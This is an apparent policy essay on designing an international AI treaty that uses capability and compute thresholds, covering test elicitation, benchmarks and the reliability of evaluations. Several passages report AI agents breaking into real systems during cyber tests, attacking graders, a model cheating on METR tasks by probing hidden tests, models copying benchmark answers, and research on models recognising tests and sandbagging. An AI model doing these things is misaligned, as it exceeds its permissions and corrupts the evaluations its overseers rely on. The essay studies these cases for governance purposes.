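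In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that the tests and audits would have any force. He notes that the leading companies already test their models before release, and says the important question is whether a bad result stops them. He also thinks the companies have given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

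### What experts said in 2024

Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, Schuett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, asked experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They invited 379 people and 166 took part, though not everyone answered every question. They defined a capability threshold as a level of ability together with adequate mitigations, and a red line as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the mitigations.

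| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Capability thresholds should show when more mitigations are needed | 1.21 |
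| Capability thresholds should decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Red lines should decide whether to pause development | 0.93 |

The experts clearly preferred capability to compute as a basis for thresholds, and only weakly supported using compute even as a filter. Compute divided them more than any other subject. Those in the private sector leaned slightly against using it to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other experts leaned in favour (0.79). In a separate public consultation, 26 of the 45 participants said that compute thresholds should complement other kinds, and only three thought compute sufficient alone.

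The experts strongly favoured using capability thresholds to require more safeguards but only mildly favoured using them to stop development. A treaty that bans dangerous models is therefore closer to the survey's red lines, which had more support as grounds for a pause.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56), and compute thresholds are easier to verify than capability thresholds. They still preferred capability thresholds, although they also agreed that the limits of current evaluations make these hard to set and apply (1.21).

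The survey provides little evidence of what rival governments would accept. Many participants belonged to the OECD's expert network, and 61 per cent of those who gave a location lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Participants answered when few people had seen AI agents do long tasks on their own.

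### A specimen clause

The Beijing line on cyberattacks shows how much a treaty would have to add. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without being told to. Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. The line forbids a system that is "able to" cause serious losses, so one government could say that the agents had proved the ability and another that they had proved the opposite. A clause that settled such arguments in advance might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

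> A Party shall not allow anyone to train further, release or transfer a model that, in at least 5 of 20 attempts, gains administrator control of a defended test network it has not encountered before. Two teams accredited by the Parties shall test the model with its safeguards removed. Each team shall have 30 working days and $500,000 worth of computing to bring out the model's best performance, and the higher result shall count. A Party that learns of a positive result shall secure every copy of the model within 24 hours and notify the other Parties.

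The clause has five parts: a task, a success rate, a standard of elicitation, a tester and a consequence.

Karnofsky recommends pairing each tripwire capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test of that capability that anyone could run in principle. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, but a positive result would be hard to dismiss. Scholefield and colleagues report a similar suggestion from another researcher, Righetti, who would start with a test that would unambiguously persuade policymakers and work backwards to a practical one. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. A biology quiz would not be enough, because a model can answer every question correctly and still be of no use to a novice in a laboratory.

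The clause sets the success rate at 25 per cent, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 25 per cent, ten attempts give an attacker a 94 per cent chance. At 5 per cent, ten attempts give 40 per cent and fifty give 92 per cent. A low rate may therefore be dangerous where failures do the attacker little harm and go unnoticed, as they often do in cyberattacks. The parties could accept a higher rate where each failure sets the attacker back months or kills the person trying. A result from twenty attempts also depends partly on chance.

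The elicitation standard sets how hard testers must try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. Without it, a state that wanted its model to pass could have a team test it for a single afternoon. The clause requires testers to remove the model's safeguards because a thief or a hostile government would remove them too. The testing budget of half a million dollars is far less than a state could spend, so a model that narrowly passes may still be dangerous if a rich attacker obtains it.

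Schuett and colleagues found more support for testing by accredited third parties (1.28) than by state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). If two teams test a system and the higher score counts, one team gains nothing by holding back as long as the other is honest.

The consequence of a positive test result affects whether anyone reports it. Under the specimen clause, a state that finds a dangerous capability loses its model while its rival carries on, so it has a reason to avoid finding one. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an arrangement among companies that removes some of this penalty. A single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In another version, the law requires each developer to run tests and to pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities. A treaty that made every party pause would keep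 a state that reported a positive result from falling behind. The leader would still have more to lose than the others because, although nobody could overtake it during the pause, it could not use its lead.

The clause also puts the burden of proof on the testers, so a model stays legal until they show that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reverse this and require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Who bears the burden matters most when test results are unclear. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the company's critical level. That admission would have no effect under the specimen clause but would stop the work if the burden were reversed. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers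 later told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. The reversed burden seems right for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophes.

### Designs that use both anchors

The EU AI Act is the best-known legal text that combines capability with compute. Scholefield and colleagues describe 10²⁵ FLOP as its definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, however, the definition rests on capability and the compute figure only creates a presumption. The test has four steps:

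1. Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the regulated class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and evaluators may establish them with benchmarks and other technical tools.
2. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will.
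3. The provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk in spite of its size. The Commission may reject the argument.
4. The Commission may also place a model below the figure in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute, benchmark results and the number of users.

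Providers of models in this class must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against theft, but the Act does not ban the models.

The legal definition looks like a capability threshold, but it compares a model with the best existing models, whereas the specimen clause tests whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. The standard rises as the best models improve, so a model can leave the class without becoming any less dangerous. The Act also gives no score at which a capability becomes high-impact. In practice, the compute figure therefore mostly determines which models are covered, because it is the only part of the test that a provider can apply without dispute.

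Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that uses training compute first and then dangerous capability. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report each customer's compute use, and states would monitor the chip trade to find anyone who avoided the cloud companies. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and decide how to count compute towards it. The institutes or other public bodies would then test every model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approved and with access to some or all of the model's internal workings. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, and could ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that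 development paused.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several earlier proposals, it would make no exception for an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China.

Under this plan, a model can't be banned for its training compute alone, which answers the complaint that compute bans hit harmless models. However, the final decision depends on "unacceptable risk", and two rival states would struggle to agree on how risky a model is. Clauses like the specimen would give the institutes a more definite standard to apply. Amodei's June proposal for domestic law is similar, with a compute threshold followed by tests for four named dangers.

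### When compute and capability disagree

The designs differ in how they treat the two hypothetical models from the start of this section. The table uses a filter of 10²⁵ FLOP, though the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the institutes to set that figure.

| Design | Assistant: 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, no dangerous ability | Biology model: 5 × 10²³ FLOP, dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ban from 10²⁴ FLOP, approval from 10²² | Illegal | Legal if inspectors approve the run |
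| Capability threshold alone | Legal | Illegal, if somebody tests it |
| Compute filter at 10²⁵ FLOP, then capability tests | Legal after testing | Legal and untested |
| EU AI Act, 2024 text | In the regulated class unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Probably outside the rules, which cover general-purpose models |

A filter works well for the assistant, whose developer loses some time and money to testing before continuing. It fails much more seriously with the biology model, which passes through unexamined. A capability threshold without a filter is better only in theory, because developers produce far more models than any institute could test thoroughly, and someone would still have to pick out the biology model from the rest.

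The obvious fix is to lower the filter, but the cost of testing limits how far it can be lowered. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $7 million at 2024 prices, which implies about $70,000 for a run of 10²³ FLOP. The specimen clause gives each of two testing teams $500,000 of computing, so testing the smaller model would cost about fourteen times as much as training it, and nobody would pay that for thousands of models.

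Testers could start with an easy test and give the limit eval only to models that do well on it. Karnofsky argues that failing an easy test should be strong evidence that a model would fail the limit eval. Lower compute thresholds for particular kinds of training data, like the one in Biden's order, would also help with specialist models. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty allows for this by letting the institutes add other measures to the compute figure. None of these changes would catch a small general-purpose model whose developer has found a much better algorithm and kept it secret. To find such a model, the agreement would need intelligence services or whistle-blowers, as a compute ban would.

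### Testing at checkpoints during training

Supporters of capability thresholds answer the timing argument by pointing out that training is gradual. Developers save copies of a model during training, and testers can examine these copies and stop the run before the model reaches the forbidden level. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that evaluation should happen at regular intervals (1.41), such as every few months or after a set increase in training compute. Testing before deployment had the most support (1.46), and testing during training had less (0.83). The experts were neutral on testing before training (0.46).

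More can go wrong between tests when they are further apart. In a ten-week training run at constant speed, if testers examine the model each time its training compute doubles, the last interval can be five weeks. If they wait for a fourfold increase, it can be seven and a half. Testing after every tenth of the run shortens each interval to a week, and compute increases by only about 11 per cent between the last two tests.

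Full tests at that rate are impractical, however, because the specimen clause gives testers 30 working days, or six weeks, for each one. If training continued while they worked, the run would be nearly over before they reported on the first checkpoint. If training paused for each test, ten tests would add sixty weeks to a ten-week run. A workable scheme would use quick automated tests at most checkpoints and start a full test only when a quick one gave a warning.

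The warning level must also be below the forbidden level by at least as much as a model can gain between tests. This is one use for the safety margin that Raman and colleagues recommend. The margin must also cover gains from post-training, which makes a model useful. A copy saved during pre-training hasn't had this later training, so a tester who only asked it questions would underestimate its capabilities. The tester would have to fine-tune each copy first, which takes little enough compute to do at a few checkpoints.

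Companies have sometimes slowed down because of what a model could do. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI found Astra was extremely good at hacking and paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Anthropic keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article unsympathetic to the policy. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Because that delay would begin only after training, it could limit what a dangerous model does next but not prevent its creation.

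Checkpoints are a good answer to the timing argument if abilities grow steadily and people can test safely. Researchers still disagree about whether abilities grow steadily, and people failed to test safely in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation, a test of how well its agents could attack computer systems. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

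*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Amodei adds in his September essay that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader. He thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

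In a treaty that relies on checkpoints, the tests themselves can be dangerous. Good elicitation gives a model tools, many attempts and freedom from its safeguards, which also put it in the best position to do damage. The specimen clause requires this treatment for the models most likely to be dangerous. It is just as troubling that OpenAI discovered its own role a week after the attack ended, because a duty to secure the model within 24 hours of a positive result would have been little use. An attack on the grader also casts doubt on the score.

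Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had failed to contain their own tests within a few months of each other.

Supporters of capability thresholds can fairly answer that these were failures of isolation, and that testers could run dangerous models on machines physically disconnected from the internet. The models would also have had the same abilities without testing, and their developers might have discovered them only after release. But strict isolation makes tests less realistic, and 80,000 Hours reports that around half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave differently in it.

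Better isolation would not be enough if an ability appeared in one large jump, because the first test to reveal it might itself cause a disaster. The parties could reduce this danger by starting with easy tests and tightening the isolation each time a model passed one. They could also forbid a developer to increase training compute by more than a set factor between full tests. This would limit the size of each step, and the model's tested capabilities would determine whether the developer could take the next one. A better algorithm could still produce a jump at the same compute, so anyone who thinks one such jump could lead to human extinction has good reason to prefer the institute's ban.

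Incidents could also count as evidence. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to be required to report harm that AI causes. A treaty could treat a confirmed break-in by a model like a positive test. Under that rule, July's attack would have stopped work on the models involved without any argument about test scores.

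## How accurately dangerous capabilities can be measured

Under the specimen clause, two teams test whether a model can take control of a defended network in at least 5 of 20 attempts. Even if both teams are honest and the developer gives them the real model and any help they ask for, their answer depends on how long they let the model work, what software they connect it to and how they score its attempts. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that these choices can have large effects.

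### Why a test shows a minimum

If a model breaks into a test network without help, it can break into networks like that one. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for the model's ability but not a maximum, however many times it fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured part of this gap. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, one model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points after staff spent two weeks improving its instructions and tools. AISI acknowledges that it may still underestimate what models can do because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't give them as much computation as it could and doesn't always build special tools for them. A treaty could give testers more access, but they still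 couldn't prove that further work wouldn't improve a model's results.

Scores can also err upwards, if a model copies the answer or the test is easier than the real task.

### Computing budget

AISI built a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no completed attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens per attempt, and it was still improving when the tokens ran out.

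The token budget also changes a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On AISI's smaller hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, each found that success rates kept rising as the budget grew.

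*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually gain more from a large inference compute budget. Testing with a small fixed budget therefore underestimates the newest models most, and those models matter most for a treaty. Extra compute doesn't always help, though. On a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

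Testing a model with too small a computing budget makes it look safer than it is, but a testing protocol can correct much of this error. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computation still lets a model complete harder tasks. A treaty could require testers to keep doubling the budget until the score stops rising, and to report the score at each step. If testers run out of money while the score is still rising, the parties will have comparable results but won't know how high the score could go.

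The parties should probably set the budget in money rather than tokens. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, does this in one of its mathematics tests, where a model gets $300 and 72 hours for each problem. As tokens become cheaper, a fixed sum buys more of them for testers and attackers alike, whereas a fixed number of tokens would fall further behind what an attacker could afford.

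AISI's ranges can also overstate a model's capability, because they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The specimen clause requires a defended network, which AISI was still developing when it published these results.

### Test software

Testers connect a model to a test through a harness, software that shows the model each task, carries out its actions and records what has happened. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, shows how much the harness can matter. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but a hacking test needs the same kind of software.

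ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. OpenAI's features preserved its private reasoning between moves and summarised the history when it grew long. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, and the 99.9 per cent run cost less than the 62.7 per cent run.

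OpenAI had found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI's staff, who knew that it could finish much harder games. The same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. If a developer can be surprised by how badly a harness suits its own model, an outside tester could easily miss the problem.

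A harness that suits a model badly lowers its score and makes it look safer. A treaty with a threshold of 80 per cent would have allowed Astra under one harness and banned it under the other. The parties could require testers to use both a common harness and the developer's own, and count the higher score. That would prevent the worst errors, although somebody might later build a harness that works better than either.

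The parties would also have to compare scores obtained with the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, used scores from different harnesses. The Next Web had published the comparison too. A government could make the same mistake when judging how fast a rival is advancing.

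### Scoring rules

In June 2026 METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks. METR's main figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time (AISI's figures above use an 80 per cent success rate). Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer.

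METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating as failure, its usual rule, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

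If a model cheats on a test, counting that as failure can make it look safer, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as success can make it look more dangerous, because copying an answer may take less skill than working it out. In a test of hacking, however, breaking into the scoring system is evidence of the ability being tested.

A treaty can specify a scoring rule in advance, so that the parties can't pick whichever rule suits them after seeing the results. Closing the loophole that allowed the cheating and rerunning the task would be better. Neither step helps with undetected cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the parties would need to agree on that too.

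### Ceilings

No test can measure ability far beyond its hardest tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because its suite had few tasks that long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the same problem in hacking. Only six of the tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens. Without that cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare models, although it knows the resulting figures are too low.

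METR responded by extending its suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours would become 160 hours, about a month's work, in a little over seven months. Testers can only estimate how hard such tasks are unless they pay people to spend a month on each. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and uses estimates for the rest.

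A ceiling on test scores makes the strongest models look safer than they are, since they all get about the same score. This does little harm if the prohibited level of ability is well within the test's range, because a model that completes every task is clearly over the limit. The parties could keep the limit within that range and agree to add harder tasks whenever the best models pass most of the existing ones. The problem is harder to fix for abilities such as automating AI research, where the dangerous level may involve tasks that take months.

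Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these tests exaggerate what models can do, because test tasks have answers that a computer can check and real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real research tasks models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. Results from METR's new tasks give his argument some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

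Naam's criticism probably applies more to AI research than to cyberattacks. An attacker's code either works or doesn't, so a model can check its progress and try again, and AISI finds that extra computation helps most on tasks of this kind. A model's ability to complete long software tasks is only weak evidence of its judgement in research, so a treaty would need separate evidence for each danger.

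### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended it as the replacement for an older test whose answers had leaked into training data. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

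In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated them under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. Some tasks rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions, and others had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

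Errors have also been found in a mathematics benchmark, Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June, which its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but a treaty that defines regulated systems by capability depends on the scores themselves.

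When a test marks correct answers as wrong, a model looks less capable, and so safer, than it is. If this flaw makes 30 of 100 tasks impossible and a model solves 60, it scores 60 per cent despite solving 86 per cent of the solvable tasks. A treaty threshold of 75 per cent would miss it.

Weak checks and leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied SWE-bench Pro solutions from the projects' records. According to Hyrax (2026), the coding software company Cursor found that one Claude model had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of its successes. The model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent when Cursor hid the records and restricted internet access.

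Using new test questions reduces the effect of leaked ones. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known security flaws. OpenAI then built a version from flaws discovered in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0 per cent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop can't be attributed to leaks alone.

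A treaty could require both sides to check every question before testing begins and to replace questions regularly. That would remove many errors, but OpenAI's two groups of reviewers looked at the same suspect tasks and disagreed about at least 49 of them. Rival governments would have more reason to disagree. Mistakes are also harder to find in AISI's most sensitive tests, because it withholds their details to prevent misuse and fewer outsiders can check them.

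### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, studied whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. They edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove thoughts about being tested, which changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Training against covert actions reduced them but also made the models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out that part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

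Later findings are mixed. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects. Some models recognise tests without prompting. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly guessed which benchmark it was taking, and Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of the transcripts from one evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

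Most of this research studies how models choose to behave, but a capability threshold depends on what they can do. A model that recognises a capability test gets a misleadingly low score only if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming without being told to, though a few noticed the test and acted differently. The search covered only the reasoning that models wrote down, and AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. The search is reasonable evidence that sandbagging was not common among those models, but weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

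Recognising a test will usually make a model look safer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it can also make a model look more dangerous, because the model may misbehave when it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. This matters less for a capability test, since the misbehaviour still shows what the model can do.

Testers with access to a model's internal workings have some remedies. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. AISI has trained detectors to recognise sandbagging from a model's internal activity. They worked well on small models but less well on a larger model doing a complicated task. A treaty could require these methods, but nobody has shown that they would catch a capable model that was trying to hide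 an ability. (A government could also train its model to fail on purpose, which is a matter of trust between states more than of measurement.)

### Whether a yes or no is enough

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that a rough measurement can be enough to tell whether a model is above or below a treaty's line. The table shows when this is true by comparing METR's results for Sol with three possible treaty lines. "Unclear" means the line falls inside METR's 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

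| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon (95% interval) | Line at 4 hours | Line at 16 hours | Line at 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Above | Unclear | Below |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Above | Unclear | Unclear |
| As success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Above | Above | Above |

With a line at 4 hours, Sol is over it whichever rule the parties choose, and their disagreement about cheating doesn't matter. With a line at 16 hours, the result depends on who has to prove what:

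- If testers must show that the model is dangerous, the whole interval has to be above 16 hours. Sol stays legal under METR's usual rule.
- If the developer must show that the model is safe, the whole interval has to be below 16 hours. Sol is banned.
- If the central estimate decides, Sol is legal when METR counts cheating as failure and banned when METR leaves it out.

Under METR's usual rule, there is a roughly 30 per cent chance that Sol's true horizon exceeds 16 hours, assuming the upper part of the interval is half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A government could reasonably consider that chance too high for a dangerous ability, while its rival did not consider it proof of a violation.

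Sol is an unusually awkward case because it cheated, but METR had the same difficulty with an earlier model. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Sol's result was clear against the 4-hour line, but that line falls within the range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the estimate doesn't establish which side of it the model is on.

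Part of the uncertainty comes from chance, which testers can reduce by making more attempts. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent, so they don't show whether the true rate is above or below the specimen clause's 25 per cent threshold. If attempts are independent and both of the clause's testing teams are equally skilled, a model with a true rate of 15 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of reaching 5 successes in one team's 20 attempts. Because the higher of the two teams' results counts, the model has a 31 per cent chance of being wrongly placed at or above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 35 per cent would fall short of 5 successes with both teams only about 1.4 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts per team and a threshold of 50 successes, both kinds of error become rarer than 1 per cent.

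Running more attempts would not correct for a poor harness, a small budget or a faulty question. Even if there were 200 attempts, they would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity if they all had the same fault.

A company can also struggle to say whether its own model has a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. In September it classed Astra as Critical. One of OpenAI's criteria is being able to carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The findings may be compatible, because Irregular's failed attempts don't show the limit of what the model can do, and the two companies may have meant different things by "hardened". If a treaty used OpenAI's wording, two governments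 that disagreed about whether it covered a model could each cite a credible test result.

A yes-or-no answer therefore works for models far from the threshold. However, developers who want the most capable legal model will build close to it, so unclear cases would probably become more common after a treaty took effect. The parties could allow for this by treating a success as lasting proof that the model has the ability, once testers had ruled out copying and weak checks. A model that failed would be permitted only temporarily, and testers would examine it again when better harnesses, larger budgets or new training methods became available. This would suit a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw, but would be of little use for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

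## Whether one state can trust another's capability results

Honest testers can get different scores for the same model. When the testers work for rival governments, each side must also consider whether the other wants to mislead it. A spring 2026 disagreement over DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much of a result outsiders can check.

### Eight months or two

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on 1 May that DeepSeek's V4 was about 8 months behind the American frontier, performing about as well as GPT-5 in its tests. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about 2 months old.

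The 2-month figure is CAISI's reading of the benchmark scores that DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek itself claimed a longer lag. The blogger Simon Willison quotes its technical paper as saying that the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's own estimate therefore differs from DeepSeek's by 2 to 5 months.

Even a difference of that size matters for policy. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. A government that accepted his argument could slow down by 8 months if it used CAISI's figure for the lead, and by perhaps 3 if it used DeepSeek's.

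### How CAISI turned scores into a gap

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of completing the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

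The odds that a model succeeds at a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where p is the probability of success, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, then converts ability into points on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

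GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 points and V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points gives

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On any given task, GPT-5.5's odds of success should be about 14 times V4's. If V4 completes a task 50 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should complete it 93 per cent of the time, and if V4's success rate is 10 per cent, GPT-5.5's should be about 60 per cent. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the ratio of the odds is probably between 11 and 18.

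The formula assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every kind of task. CAISI's results for the separate benchmarks don't look like that:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
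| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
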